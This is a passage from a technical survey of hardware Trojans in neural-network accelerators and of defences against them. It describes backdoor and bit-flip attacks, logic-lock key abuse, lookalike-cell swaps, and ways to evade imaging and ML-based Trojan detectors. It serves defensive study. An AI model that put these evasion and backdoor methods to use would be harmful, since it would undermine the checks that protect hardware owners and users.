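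The method divides the proof into short steps, each covering one clock cycle. Duque Antón and colleagues report that it found every sequential Trojan (one triggered by past inputs or elapsed time) in the accelerators on Trust-Hub, a public collection of test circuits. They contrast it with bounded model checking, which examines a limited number of clock cycles and misses triggers that take longer. Another older technique looks for circuitry that never affects the output during tests. An attacker can defeat it by ensuring that some test exercises the Trojan's gates without satisfying the trigger.

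The counter that Ahmed and colleagues hid in FINN's accelerators is a sequential Trojan, so this proof should expose it. A Trojan that responds only to the current picture does the same thing in both copies. The basic version of *HAMLOCK* and the attack by Clements and Lao both work this way, so they would probably go undetected.

Stored weights cause another difficulty. An accelerator's results depend on the weights in its memory, and two copies in arbitrary states could hold different weights, so the engineer would have to specify that both hold the same ones. Warnecke and colleagues' programmable Trojan should still be visible, since its own small memory could be empty in one copy and full in the other.

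The method also needs the design's source description, which a supplier may refuse to provide. It runs before manufacture, so it offers no protection against Trojans that the foundry adds.

### Measuring power and timing

A Trojan's trigger circuit must continuously check for its condition, so it uses a little power even when the payload is inactive. In side-channel analysis, an investigator looks for such traces by measuring power, timing or emissions while the chip processes known inputs, then comparing the results with those from a golden chip, one known to be free of Trojans.

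Process variation limits what this comparison can reveal. Repeating a measurement averages out instrument noise, but not the manufacturing differences between this chip and the Trojan-free chips it is compared with. The investigator can look for smaller effects by measuring one region at a time or by comparing identical parts of the same chip. An accelerator has many identical multipliers to compare, but comparing them would reveal nothing if the attacker had altered them all in the same way.

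A golden chip is also hard to obtain. Testers usually measure a few chips, then take them apart and inspect them under a microscope. If the chips match the layout, their measurements become the reference for the rest, so the reliability of the result depends on the inspection.

Designers can instead build detection circuits into the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* points out that a dishonest foundry can alter these circuits too.

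### A blind trial of chip imaging

Imaging compares the finished chip with its layout, so it requires an honest designer but no reference chip known to be Trojan-free. The strongest published evidence comes from a 2023 trial by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. It used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, each with finer features than the last.

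The red team arranged ten differences between each chip and its design file, at random positions. Some were extra logic cells (small standard circuits such as a NAND gate) in places where the file showed only filler. The others were logic cells of the wrong type. The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Its software checked every cell against the file. To find cells of the wrong type, it compared each cell with another on the same chip that was supposed to be identical.

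| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

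The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. (An earlier slide in the same talk gives six added and four replaced cells per chip, instead of four added and six replaced.) The team raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. On the 28 nm chip, only about one flagged cell in 50 was a real change, but engineers can examine a few hundred cells by eye.

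Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method scales to large chips, but their figures suggest that this would take many microscopes. They took 36 hours to image less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about five months to image 100 square millimetres. Many AI accelerators are larger than that and have features much finer than 28 nm.

The three changes may have been missed because the images were too poor or because some cells really do look alike. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out which. They compared the positions of the vias, which are vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots, and averaged many copies of each cell to suppress noise. Their software found all of the red team's changes. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but more on the 65 nm chip, where it mistook bright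 flaws in the images for vias.

This result may overstate how well imaging works, because the red team placed its changes at random, while a real attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see. In all four generations, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with different functions that look identical or nearly identical from the back. Most of the pairs are opposites. One cell passes a signal on while the other inverts it, or one supplies a constant 0 and the other a constant 1. The researchers used such swaps to design a backdoor that gives an attacker unauthorized privileges on a small processor called Ibex.

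*EVHA* (2022) promised a system that could detect "the smallest possible change to a design" in electron microscope images. That now looks impossible for images like those in the 2023 trial. Dorschel and colleagues limit their claim to these images and note that methods that make dopants visible could separate some of the pairs. They also suggest that designers avoid the lookalike cells, which would be much cheaper.

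An attacker would also have trouble using these swaps in an accelerator. A swap inverts a signal permanently, so one in the middle of a multiplier would corrupt ordinary results, and the chip would fail its first test. The attacker would need to invert a signal that rarely matters, such as one that controls an unusual operating mode.

Microscope imaging also destroys the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a foundry might pay for a second set of masks and alter only part of a batch, if the attack were valuable enough. If it altered one chip in 100, an inspector would have to take apart 299 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Even for chips as small as the 28 nm one, imaging that many would take more than a year of microscope time. The 2022 paper instead images a chip's magnetic field, which leaves the chip intact, though it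 tested the idea on FPGA circuits as stand-ins. X-ray imaging can also leave the chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues it needs a particle accelerator or gives limited detail.

### The claim that small Trojans are undetectable

*HAMLOCK* describes its Trojan as undetectable, with overheads "as low as 0.01%" that process variation easily hides. The three-neuron version adds about 100 square micrometres of circuitry and 0.0237 milliwatts of power consumption to every accelerator, so the percentages depend entirely on the accelerator's size.

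| Accelerator | Original area (µm²) | Area added | Original power (mW) | Power added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.10% | 0.70 | 3.39% |
| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.06% | 51.60 | 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | below 0.01% | 186.70 | 0.01% |

The researchers ran no hardware detection tests, so these figures are the only support for the claim. They are good evidence that measuring total power would not reveal the Trojan in the two larger power consumers. The evidence is weaker for VGG-16, where the Trojan uses one-thirtieth of the power.

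A Trojan's small size does not hide it from imaging, because the software checks each cell individually. On the 28 nm chip, Puschner and colleagues' ten changes made up 0.0007% of the cells, and the blue team found all the added cells. The *HAMLOCK* circuits take up at least 0.0025% of the area of each of the three accelerators, and they consist of added comparators and gates, which imaging finds most reliably. If a foundry added them to an honest designer's layout, an inspector would have a very good chance of finding them.

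In *HAMLOCK*'s scenarios, however, the customer hands over a trained network, and the manufacturer may also design the accelerator. If it does, the layout itself contains the Trojan, so comparing images of the chip with the layout would miss even a much bigger one.

*HAMLOCK* suggests that future design tools could compare a network's planned flow of data with the chip's layout. This might well work, since an ordinary image classifier shouldn't contain a path that runs straight from an early neuron to the logits. But someone other than the attacker would have to run the tool.

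### When no reference can be trusted

The same problem affects most of the other methods when the designer or an IP supplier is dishonest.

| Method | Reference | Dishonest foundry | Dishonest designer or IP supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | the network run on another computer | works if a test hits the trigger | works if a test hits the trigger |
| Equivalence checking | trusted source description | runs too early to help | fails, because the source contains the Trojan |
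| Comparing two copies of the design | the design itself | runs too early to help | finds triggers that depend on earlier inputs or time, if the buyer has the source |
| Side-channel analysis | golden chip | works if clean chips exist and the effect is large enough | fails, because every chip contains the Trojan |
| Imaging | layout | works well for added cells | fails, because the layout contains the Trojan |

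Someone who buys a finished accelerator usually has neither its source code nor its layout, so they must rely on functional testing, perhaps combined with checks on the chip's outputs during use. This lack of access also explains the interest in detectors that learn general features of Trojans and so need no reference for the particular chip.

### Fooling detectors that use machine learning

HTnet is a neural network designed to detect Trojans from power measurements. Its developers trained it on recordings from circuits with known Trojans, and it needs no golden chip. However, it relies on the power use of an activated Trojan, so testers still have to trigger the Trojan.

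A detector of this kind has the same weakness as the image classifiers it might protect. Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani (2024), in *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace*, calculated a pattern of extra power use that makes HTnet classify a Trojan as harmless. If x is the power recording and C the detector, they looked for a single disturbance δ such that

C(x + δ) = "no Trojan", with 0 ≤ δ(t) ≤ ε at every moment t

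for as many Trojan recordings as possible. The disturbance can't be negative, because an added circuit can only increase the power used. The researchers then designed circuits that consume power in this pattern. The first versions for custom chips needed 5 to 12 transistors. Simplifying the pattern to two power levels reduced this to one.

In simulations of six encryption circuits, the share of Trojan recordings that HTnet recognised fell from 92–100% to zero. On a physical FPGA, it fell to 0.7% or less. Counting only the single transistor is slightly misleading, since the chip also has to store the pattern and switch the transistor on and off at the right moments. The disguise's power use also peaks at 0.5 to 2 milliwatts, depending on the circuit, roughly 20 to 250 times that of *HAMLOCK*'s Trojans. At its peak, the disguise would raise the power use of the small VGG-16 accelerator by at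 least 70%. An inspector who knew roughly how much power the chip should use might notice the increase with an ordinary power meter, even if HTnet missed the Trojan.

Omidi and colleagues also tried to repair the detector. Filtering out frequencies that the original circuits don't normally produce restored detection to 100% for two of the six circuits, but only to 48% and 33% for two others. They found no suitable filter for the remaining two. An attacker could evade the filter by using more power, between 11 and 35 milliwatts in these tests. Adversarial training, in which the detector learns from disturbed recordings, helped against weak disturbances but not strong ones, and made the detector less accurate on normal recordings.

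Adversarial training worked better for a detector that examines designs. *R-HTDetector* (Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network that classifies each wire in a netlist by its surroundings, such as the number of nearby gates and the distance to the nearest storage element. The attacker replaces some of the Trojan's gates with logically equivalent ones, which changes these surroundings but not what the Trojan does. The attacker is allowed to query the detector repeatedly and see the suspicion score it gives each wire.

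These changes reduced the share of Trojan wires that the detector recognised by up to 61.8%. After adversarial training, it recognised more than 78% of Trojan wires on average under every attack, compared with 75.2% for unmodified Trojans. Missing a quarter of the wires is not too serious, since an engineer who finds one can trace the rest. False alarms may be a bigger problem. A large design has millions of wires, so if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, the engineer would have to check tens of thousands.

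### Hiding the design from the foundry

A designer can try to make the chip harder to sabotage instead of searching for a Trojan afterwards. In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a second, trusted factory adds the rest. The first factory never sees the complete circuit, so it has trouble finding the right place for a Trojan.

Split manufacturing requires a trusted factory that can finish another company's wafers precisely. The first factory can also guess many of the missing connections, since design tools tend to place connected cells close together, and the repeated structure of an accelerator presumably makes guessing easier. For a chip like Taalas's HC1, if the second factory printed the metal layers that contain the weights, the first would not learn the weights from the layout. However, split manufacturing would not prevent sabotage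 that requires no understanding of the design, such as making the transistors wear out early.

In logic locking, the designer has one foundry do all the manufacturing but withholds a secret key from it. Added gates let the circuit work properly only with this key, a string of bits that the designer loads after manufacture. The main purpose is to stop the foundry from selling extra copies, but hiding its function should also make the circuit harder for an attacker to alter usefully.

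An attacker who has the locked netlist and one working chip can often calculate the key with a logic solver. Designers responded with locks in which each wrong key causes wrong outputs for very few inputs, so each attempt gives the solver little information. With two well-known locks, a wrong key of k bits affects only one input in 2ᵏ, but this also means that a chip with a wrong key works almost perfectly.

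Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, exploit exactly this. Their attacker is a foundry that makes extra chips, activates them with a carefully chosen wrong key and sells them on the grey market. With the right key, the locked neuron computes its activation normally. With a wrong one, it makes a large error whenever the activation falls within a small range, and the key determines where that range lies. The attacker leaves the network's weights alone and trains the key instead, looking for

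k* = argminₖ L(k)

where the loss L is low if pictures of one chosen class get wrong answers and all other pictures get the right ones.

Xu and colleagues simulated this attack on three networks, each with one locked neuron. In the largest, ResNeXt29, the chosen key lowered accuracy on the target class by 74 percentage points on average, and on the other classes by only 1.7. In a much smaller digit-recognition network, accuracy on the target class fell by about 40 points, and one of the keys also lowered accuracy on another class by 22 points. The attacker had little influence over which wrong answer the network gave. Trying to steer ResNet-18 towards a particular class made that answer only 1.15 percentage points more likely on average, because the key controls where the error occurs but not how large it is.

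An inspector with a microscope would find nothing wrong with such a chip, because its circuit matches the layout exactly and only the stored key differs. An ordinary accuracy test would probably reveal the attack. The attack affects every picture of the chosen class, so it would lower ResNeXt29's accuracy on a balanced ten-class test by about nine points. Customers who buy from the designer also have some protection if the designer, rather than the foundry, loads the keys.

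## Training networks to withstand errors caused by the chip

An owner who can't rule out a Trojan can still try to train a network that gives correct answers despite it. Engineers already use a similar method, called hardware-aware training, for chips that haven't been tampered with but compute imprecisely. They simulate the chip's errors during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. This doesn't require the chip's source description or layout, so even someone who buys a finished accelerator can do it.

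### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss L on a set of labelled examples. A defender who expects errors from the chip would instead want to solve

min_θ max_{δθ ∈ A} mean_{(x, y)} max_{δh ∈ B} L(θ + δθ, δh; x, y)

where y is the correct answer for picture x, A is the set of weight errors the chip can cause, and B is the set of activation errors. For each picture, the chip chooses the activation error that does the most damage. It chooses a single weight error for all the pictures together, because a flipped bit in weight memory stays there from one picture to the next. The owner then chooses the weights for which this worst outcome is least bad. If a Trojan can swap weights for some pictures and not others, the choice of δθ has to move inside the average as well.

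Whether training can protect the network depends on what A and B contain. If the chip can change each activation by at most 0.1, training may well find weights that withstand every such change. But if the chip can write any values into the last hidden layer, it can produce any answer the network is able to give. The worst loss is then high for every useful network, so training can't lower it.

Even if an attacker can change only a few bits, there can be too many possible errors to check them all. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 8 million bits, so an attacker who can flip two of them has 32 trillion pairs to choose from. Training programs therefore use a quick search to look for damaging errors, which may miss the worst one.

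The damage from a backdoor doesn't appear in an average over ordinary pictures. To cover the stop-sign attack by Warnecke and colleagues, the owner would also have to maximise over changes δx to the picture, without knowing which pattern the attacker will use. Most work on chip errors has had the simpler aim of preserving overall accuracy.

### Training with simulated noise

Hardware-aware training usually optimizes a network's average performance under random errors rather than its performance under the worst error. It is mainly used for analog chips, which compute with physical quantities such as current, charge or light. These chips can save a lot of energy, but their components vary and their signals are noisy.

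*A compact butterfly-style silicon photonic-electronic neural chip for hardware-efficient deep learning* (2021) describes the procedure for an optical chip. The components that split light between two paths did not divide it exactly as designed, so the researchers first measured how the real chip responded. They then trained a second neural network to predict those responses and used it as a stand-in for the chip, because training needs gradients, which a physical chip can't supply. In each training step, the program runs examples through the stand-in with random noise added, calculates the loss, and works backwards to find better settings for the chip's controls.

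If sabotage already affects the chip's measurements, this procedure will compensate for it as it would for a manufacturing flaw. A Trojan that has not been triggered does not affect the measurements, so the network does not learn to tolerate it.

A short calculation gives part of the reason why noise in training helps. If each activation receives independent random noise with an average of zero and a small variance σ², then

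mean L(h + noise) ≈ L(h) + (σ²/2) · Σᵢ ∂²L/∂hᵢ²

The second term is large where the loss curves steeply upwards. Training with noise therefore favours flatter regions, where a small error barely changes the loss. However, this approximation is of little use for large noise. *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness* (2024) mentions a nearly four-fold improvement in forecasting accuracy on a time-series task, but says it is unclear how networks adapt so well, especially to noise that affects many values in a related way.

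The noise in a real chip also changes with temperature and age. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, simulated this by adding noise to the activations of image classifiers and varying its standard deviation σ from 0.1 to 3, a range earlier work had reported for analog hardware. A network trained with σ = 1 came closest to the best achievable accuracy when the test noise also had σ = 1, and was further below it when the noise was weaker or stronger.

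Their solution is to draw a new noise level during training instead of fixing one:

σ_var ~ N(α · σ_train, τ)

noise ~ N(0, σ_var)

N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation b. σ_train is the level measured on the chip, τ controls how widely the simulated levels vary, and α corrects a shift that the sampling introduces.

Wang and colleagues compared each method with a ceiling, obtained by training a separate network for every noise level and testing each at its own level. If the ceiling is 90%, 80% and 60% at three levels, and a single network reaches 70%, 80% and 40%, that network scores 190/230, or about 83% of the ceiling. Varying the noise raised the reported robustness from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small pictures. These figures appear to be shares of the ceiling, not the percentage of pictures classified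 correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tried quantizing a network to 4 bits and training with SAM, a method that directly targets flat regions. Both helped, but less than training with noise. Flatness, at least the kind SAM targets, is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

Varying the noise level during training might help against a foundry that secretly made components that become noisier with age. But the simulated errors are random and average out to zero, so the training does not cover a Trojan whose errors depend on the input image.

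### Trojans in optical accelerators

Many optical accelerators carry activations as light and apply the weights with microrings, tiny loops that each remove part of the light at one wavelength. The weight depends on how closely the ring is tuned to that wavelength, and heat changes the tuning. *Control-free and efficient integrated photonic neural networks via hardware-aware training and pruning* (2024) found that a drift of tens of picometres (trillionths of a metre) reduced a small digit-recognition network's accuracy from 99.0% to 67.0%.

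The researchers also considered components that store a weight by partly crystallising a material. A 5 °C variation in the crystallisation temperature shifts a weight by eight distinguishable levels, which could lower accuracy from 99.0% to 63.2%. They trained the network towards weights that are less sensitive to such shifts and need less power. This raised accuracy from 63.2% to 98.5%, and the network did not need retraining for each type of damage. On a physical chip, a two-layer network trained this way reached 95.0% accuracy.

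*SafeLight* (Afifi, Thakkar and Pasricha, 2024) studies what happens when Trojans, rather than natural causes, produce these errors. When Trojans tampered with 10% of the microrings in a leading optical accelerator design, the largest loss of accuracy ranged from 7.49% to 80.46%, depending on the network. The paper proposes ways to make the accelerator more robust and reports that the best of them effectively recover the lost accuracy.

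That is encouraging, because it suggests that defences can limit the damage from sabotaged components as well as natural errors. The result may not hold against an attacker who can study the finished network before choosing which rings to alter, because the most damaging 10% may be much worse than a typical 10%. Altering a tenth of the rings one by one would be a large change to the chip, but an attacker might get a similar effect from fewer changes, for example by making one heater warm several neighbouring rings.

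### Training against flipped bits

On a digital chip, the natural error to simulate is a flipped bit. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues developed an influential version of this training in 2021. Their main aim was to save energy by running memory at a lower voltage, which makes some bits unreliable. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. The program quantizes the current weights, as the chip would.
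2. It flips each bit with a small probability r.
3. It calculates the gradients of the loss with and without the flips.
4. It updates the original, unflipped weights with the average of the two gradients.
5. It cuts off any weight that has grown beyond a fixed limit.

Limiting weights to a small range, called clipping, helps a network withstand bit errors because it makes the network use many weights to produce a large logit. Training still rewards large differences between logits, and no single small weight can produce them. Suppose a network needs a contribution of 1 to a logit from activations that are all 1. It could use one weight of 1 or ten weights of 0.1. With 8-bit weights ranging from −1 to 1, flipping the highest bit changes a weight by about 1, which removes the whole contribution. If the weights range only from −0.1 to 0.1, the same flip changes a weight by about 0.1 and removes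 a tenth of the contribution.

By training with random bit flips, Stutz and colleagues cut energy use by 20% on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, while losing no more than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. This training is poor preparation for an attacker, who chooses which bits to flip. Rakin, He and Fan ruined ResNet-18 by flipping 13 bits that they found with a search. If training flips each bit with a probability of 0.1%, the chance of flipping those 13 bits together is 10⁻³⁹. Other combinations do similar damage, but the worst of them will rarely occur in training with random flips.

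Adversarial bit-error training therefore replaces the random flips in step 2 with flips chosen by a gradient search. Stutz and colleagues tested networks trained this way against attackers who could flip up to 320 bits. Without this training, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing. With it, accuracy under attack was about 74%, still far below the network's accuracy without an attack.

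Another approach is to store weights without high bits that an attacker could flip. In a binary network, each weight is either +a or −a and takes up one bit, so a flip always changes it by 2a. In 2020, He, Rakin and colleagues tested binary weights and a milder method that pushes the weights towards two values. With these defences, an attacker needed 19.3 times as many flips for ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11 to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11%.

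Binary networks are usually less accurate even before any bits are flipped. In 2021, Rakin and colleagues compensated for this by adding channels to the layers of a network whose weights and activations were both binary. On ImageNet, 5,000 chosen bit flips reduced the accuracy of an ordinary binary network from 51.9% to 4.3%, and that of the enlarged network from 60.9% to 37.1%.

Having to flip thousands of bits would be a serious obstacle for someone using Rowhammer, who has to find weak memory cells in the right places, but a smaller one for a Trojan that substitutes weights on their way into the accelerator, as in Warnecke and colleagues' attack. Five thousand binary weights fit in 625 bytes, plus the space needed for their addresses. An attacker might avoid storing each address by replacing a continuous block. Judging how much a defence would hinder a Trojan therefore requires converting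 the number of flipped bits into the circuit area the Trojan would need.

More recent work protects weights without retraining the network, which matters for large models because training them is expensive. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) does this for optical accelerators, and reports that effective protection before an attack and repair afterwards were both unexplored there. One of its defenses stores sensitive weights in unary, where the value is the number of ones. In binary, level 5 is 101, and flipping the first bit turns it into level 1. In unary, level 5 is 1111100, and flipping any bit changes it by one level. Unary takes seven bits here instead of three, so the method uses it only where an error would do the most damage.

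After an attack, the method also looks for altered weights and locks them to limit the damage. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of normal, and the protection needed about 2% more memory. Both steps need circuits to decode or check the weights, and a supplier could have altered those circuits too if they are on the suspect chip.

Limiting the size of weights (clipping) does not reliably defend language models, because the bit flips that Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan found did not need unusually large weights. Clipping might still help if the network learned to spread its computation over more weights, but testing this would require training a large language model with clipping.

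### Working around known damage

A defender who knows which parts of a chip are faulty no longer has to prepare for every possible error. The defender first tests the chip to map its faults. The training program then holds the affected weights at the values the chip will use, often zero, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

In 2018, Zhang, Gu and colleagues studied faults in accelerators built like Google's TPU, which have a large grid of multiply-accumulate units. Accuracy fell significantly when as few as 0.006% of the units were faulty. Bypassing the faulty units and retraining the network allowed the accelerator to work with up to half of its units faulty, and in the best case accuracy fell by only 0.1%. The retraining took less than 12 minutes per chip.

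Sometimes the owner can avoid retraining by moving weights to different places. The neurons within a layer have no natural order. If a matrix P rearranges them, then

Wₖ₊₁ Pᵀ φₖ(P Wₖ hₖ₋₁) = Wₖ₊₁ φₖ(Wₖ hₖ₋₁)

so the network computes the same function in any order, apart from rounding. If one memory cell always returns zero, the owner can choose an order that puts a weight of 0.02 there instead of one of 0.9.

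Both methods could help against sabotage that makes a chip wear out early. An owner could test the chip every few months and update the map. Normally, each chip needs its own version of the network, which is awkward for a company with a million cars on the road. If altered masks had damaged every chip in the same way, a single version might be enough.

The swapped wires described by Heidary and Joardar would be harder to map. A slow multiplier fails only for some pairs of numbers, so marking it "good" or "faulty" loses information. The owner could bypass every multiplier that ever makes a mistake, but would have none left if they all contain the same swap.

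A Trojan that activates only on a rare trigger will not be on the fault map. Moving the weights might still disrupt a Trojan designed to tamper with a particular neuron, but only by accident or if the attacker doesn't know the new order.

### Forcing the attacker to build a bigger Trojan

Training may also help indirectly, by making a Trojan easier to find. The attack in Clements and Lao's 2018 paper alters very few neurons, so they expected hardware tests such as side-channel analysis to miss it. At the end of the paper, they suggested adversarial training before production, which means training the network on disturbed examples with the correct labels. If this made the network harder to fool, the attacker would have to alter more neurons, and the active Trojan might then disturb the chip's power use enough for a test to detect it.

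They preferred this combination partly because the alternatives looked worse. Monitoring a chip during use seemed expensive. Hiding the design through obfuscation or split manufacturing seemed weak, because neural networks are so regular that there is little to hide. Running several different networks and comparing their answers would require too much hardware.

Clements and Lao presented the idea as an opinion and said that they were investigating it. They also noted that the training half would be difficult, because adversarial training normally uses altered pictures, while the Trojan alters hidden layers, where the defender has much less control over the examples. As of October 2026, no test of the combination appears to have been published. A fair test would have to disturb the activations during training, then run the original attack on both networks, count the altered neurons and design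 the circuits needed to alter them.

Lao later received funding for a broader version of this aim. According to Clemson University, the US National Science Foundation gave him a $500,000 CAREER award, which supports researchers early in their careers. Grantome, a database of research grants, gives a budget period from May 2021 to April 2026 and describes four parts:

- new attacks, including a backdoor that combines the algorithm with the hardware
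- defences that use the hardware to make networks more robust against an untrusted chip supply chain
- signatures that protect the integrity of a model
- ways to recover a model after a fault attack

The second part is the closest to the 2018 proposal, but little of the published work seems to address it. *CAREER*, a poster about the project (Lao, 2022), listed four papers. Two were about poisoning training data, one was about altered pictures, and one described a watermark for accelerators, a hidden mark that helps a designer prove ownership of a copied design. A watermark protects the designer from the customer or foundry, but the owner of a network also needs protection from the designer.

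Lao's group at Tufts University lists its papers up to October 2026, and none of the titles plainly describes a defence of this kind. The nearest include *NNTesting* (2023), on generating test inputs that reveal fault attacks, and *UltraClean* (2026), on training networks to withstand backdoor attacks. The list doesn't show which papers the award funded, and some relevant work may appear in papers whose titles don't mention it. But a five-year project with this explicit goal has not produced an obvious answer to the question that Clements and Lao raised.

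### How much a larger margin helps

Without an experiment, the proposal can at least be checked on paper. Let g be the margin, the difference between the largest logit and the second-largest. Suppose that g is 4 and that a disturbance δ to the activations changes this difference by at most K = 0.5 per unit of size:

|g(δ) − g(0)| ≤ K · ‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The answer cannot flip between these two classes as long as

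‖δ‖ < g(0) / K = 4 / 0.5 = 8

If the same holds for the other classes, every disturbance smaller than 8 is harmless, even one an attacker has chosen carefully. Training can enlarge this safe region by raising the margin or lowering K.

This also explains how a network can tolerate random errors and still fail from chosen ones. Suppose the last hidden layer has 1,000 neurons, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each. The total disturbance has a size of about 32, four times the safe limit. But the noise's effects on the margin mostly cancel out, so the margin typically changes by no more than about 0.5, and the network will pass practically any number of random tests. An attacker who pushes every neuron in the most harmful direction can flip the answer with a disturbance only a quarter as large.

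The guarantee limits the total size of a disturbance, but Clements and Lao's proposal depends on the number of altered neurons. Suppose all 1,000 neurons affect the margin equally, and changing one of them by 1 moves the margin by about 0.016. To overcome a margin of 4, the attacker can change 253 neurons by 1 each, or a single neuron by 253. If training doubles the margin to 8, the attacker can still change just one neuron, now by 506, and the payload need not contain much more circuitry.

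The proposal works better if the chip limits how large an activation can be. With 8-bit activations and a step of 0.05, the largest possible value is 12.75. The attacker would then need at least 20 neurons for a margin of 4 and 40 for a margin of 8. Clements and Lao's attack also had to alter far more neurons when activations had an upper limit. Adversarial training would therefore make most sense together with narrow number formats or activation functions that level off.

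Even so, a Trojan doesn't always have to be bigger to alter more neurons. On an accelerator that reuses its multipliers, one malicious circuit could alter 40 activations one after another. A larger Trojan also draws its extra power mainly while it is active, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to measure the chip while the Trojan is dormant. The larger circuit takes up more space even when dormant, but the imaging in Puschner and colleagues' trial already found single added cells.

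Calculating the safe region for an earlier layer is difficult too. A simple method multiplies together the maximum factors by which each later layer can amplify an error. If ten layers can each double the error, K = 1,024, and a margin of 4 guarantees safety only for disturbances up to about 0.004. The true limit may be far higher, but the owner can't rely on it without a better calculation.

Training offers no lasting protection against a payload that changes the logits directly, as in the attack on FINN and in *HAMLOCK*, which survived fine-tuning. If the largest logit exceeds the second-largest by a margin of 4, adding 5 to the second-largest changes the answer, and if better training raises the margin to 40, the Trojan can add 41. Raising the margin further doesn't stop the attack, because the correct logit has to fit in the same number format as the false one.

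## Using hardware noise and imprecision against adversarial inputs

Training can't stop a malicious chip from replacing the network's logits with its own. But much of the research on hardware and robustness concerns a different attacker, an outsider who alters the image before it reaches a chip that hasn't been tampered with. The chip's errors may help against this attacker, who usually calculates the perturbation δx for a network that computes exactly. A chip that computes slightly differently may not give the wrong answer the attacker intended. Imprecise chips also tend to use less energy, so the owner might get this protection without using more energy.

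### IBM's experiment on an analog chip

Analog in-memory computing calculates a layer's weighted sums inside the memory that stores the weights. In phase-change memory, each cell contains a material that conducts electricity better when more of it has crystallised. The chip stores a weight as a conductance and applies an activation as a voltage. The current through the cell is the product of the two, and the currents flowing into a shared wire add up to the weighted sum. The result is only approximate:

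y = (W + ΔW)x + η

Here x stands for the activations entering the layer and ΔW for the weight noise. Part of the weight noise comes from inaccurate programming and stays the same until someone reprograms the chip, while the rest fluctuates from one reading to the next. The output noise η comes from the amplifiers and other circuits that handle the finished sum.

*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at IBM Research Europe that tested whether this noise protects a network. The researchers ran a small ResNet, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, on a chip that can hold about 4.2 million weights. They attacked the network in three ways. PGD (projected gradient descent) follows the gradient of the loss, changing the pixels in small steps that make the network more wrong. The other two attacks, Square and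 OnePixel, don't use gradients. Square makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack, and OnePixel searches for one or a few pixels to alter.

The team compared five platforms. The success rate of an attack counted only pictures that the platform classified correctly without an attack.

| Platform | Clean accuracy | Resistance to the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, 32-bit floating point | 88.42% | lowest |
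| Network retrained with simulated noise, 32-bit floating point | 87.80% | higher |
| Simulated digital accelerator, 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 86.56% | higher still |
| Simulated analog chip | 84.85% | close to the physical chip |
| Physical analog chip | 84.31% | highest |

The physical chip lost 4.11 points of clean accuracy compared with the original network, but it was the hardest to fool with all three attacks. Part of the benefit came from retraining meant to recover accuracy lost to analog noise. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2025) also reports that such training significantly improves robustness to altered inputs.

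The comparison slightly favours the physical chip, because the attacks on it were calculated on the simulated chip, while the attacks on every other platform were calculated on that platform itself. Comparing the simulated chip with the digital accelerator is therefore fairer, and the simulated chip was also harder to fool than the accelerator.

Whether this protection is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of the pictures that the digital accelerator normally gets right, and on 40% of those that the analog chip normally gets right. Accuracy under attack is then about 43% on the digital accelerator and 51% on the analog chip. The analog chip is 2.25 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter at least about a quarter of all pictures. An owner who has already chosen an analog chip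 to save energy has accepted this loss of accuracy anyway.

Lammie and colleagues also simulated RoBERTa, a language model whose 125 million parameters would not fit on the chip. It too became harder to fool, while its clean accuracy fell from 86.20% to 81.96%. The gain in robustness is harder to interpret here because the attack often changed the meaning of the text. In one example, the attack replaced "museums and art galleries" with "movie?", so the original label may no longer have been correct.

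### Output noise, weight noise and access to the chip

To find out which noise mattered, Lammie and colleagues simulated one source at a time, adjusting its strength until accuracy fell by 5 points. Output noise gave more protection than weight noise. Noise that changed during use gave the same protection as noise that stayed fixed.

Their proposed explanation is that weight noise depends on the input. If each weight has an independent random error with standard deviation σ_w, the error in a weighted sum has a standard deviation of

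σ_w · ‖x‖

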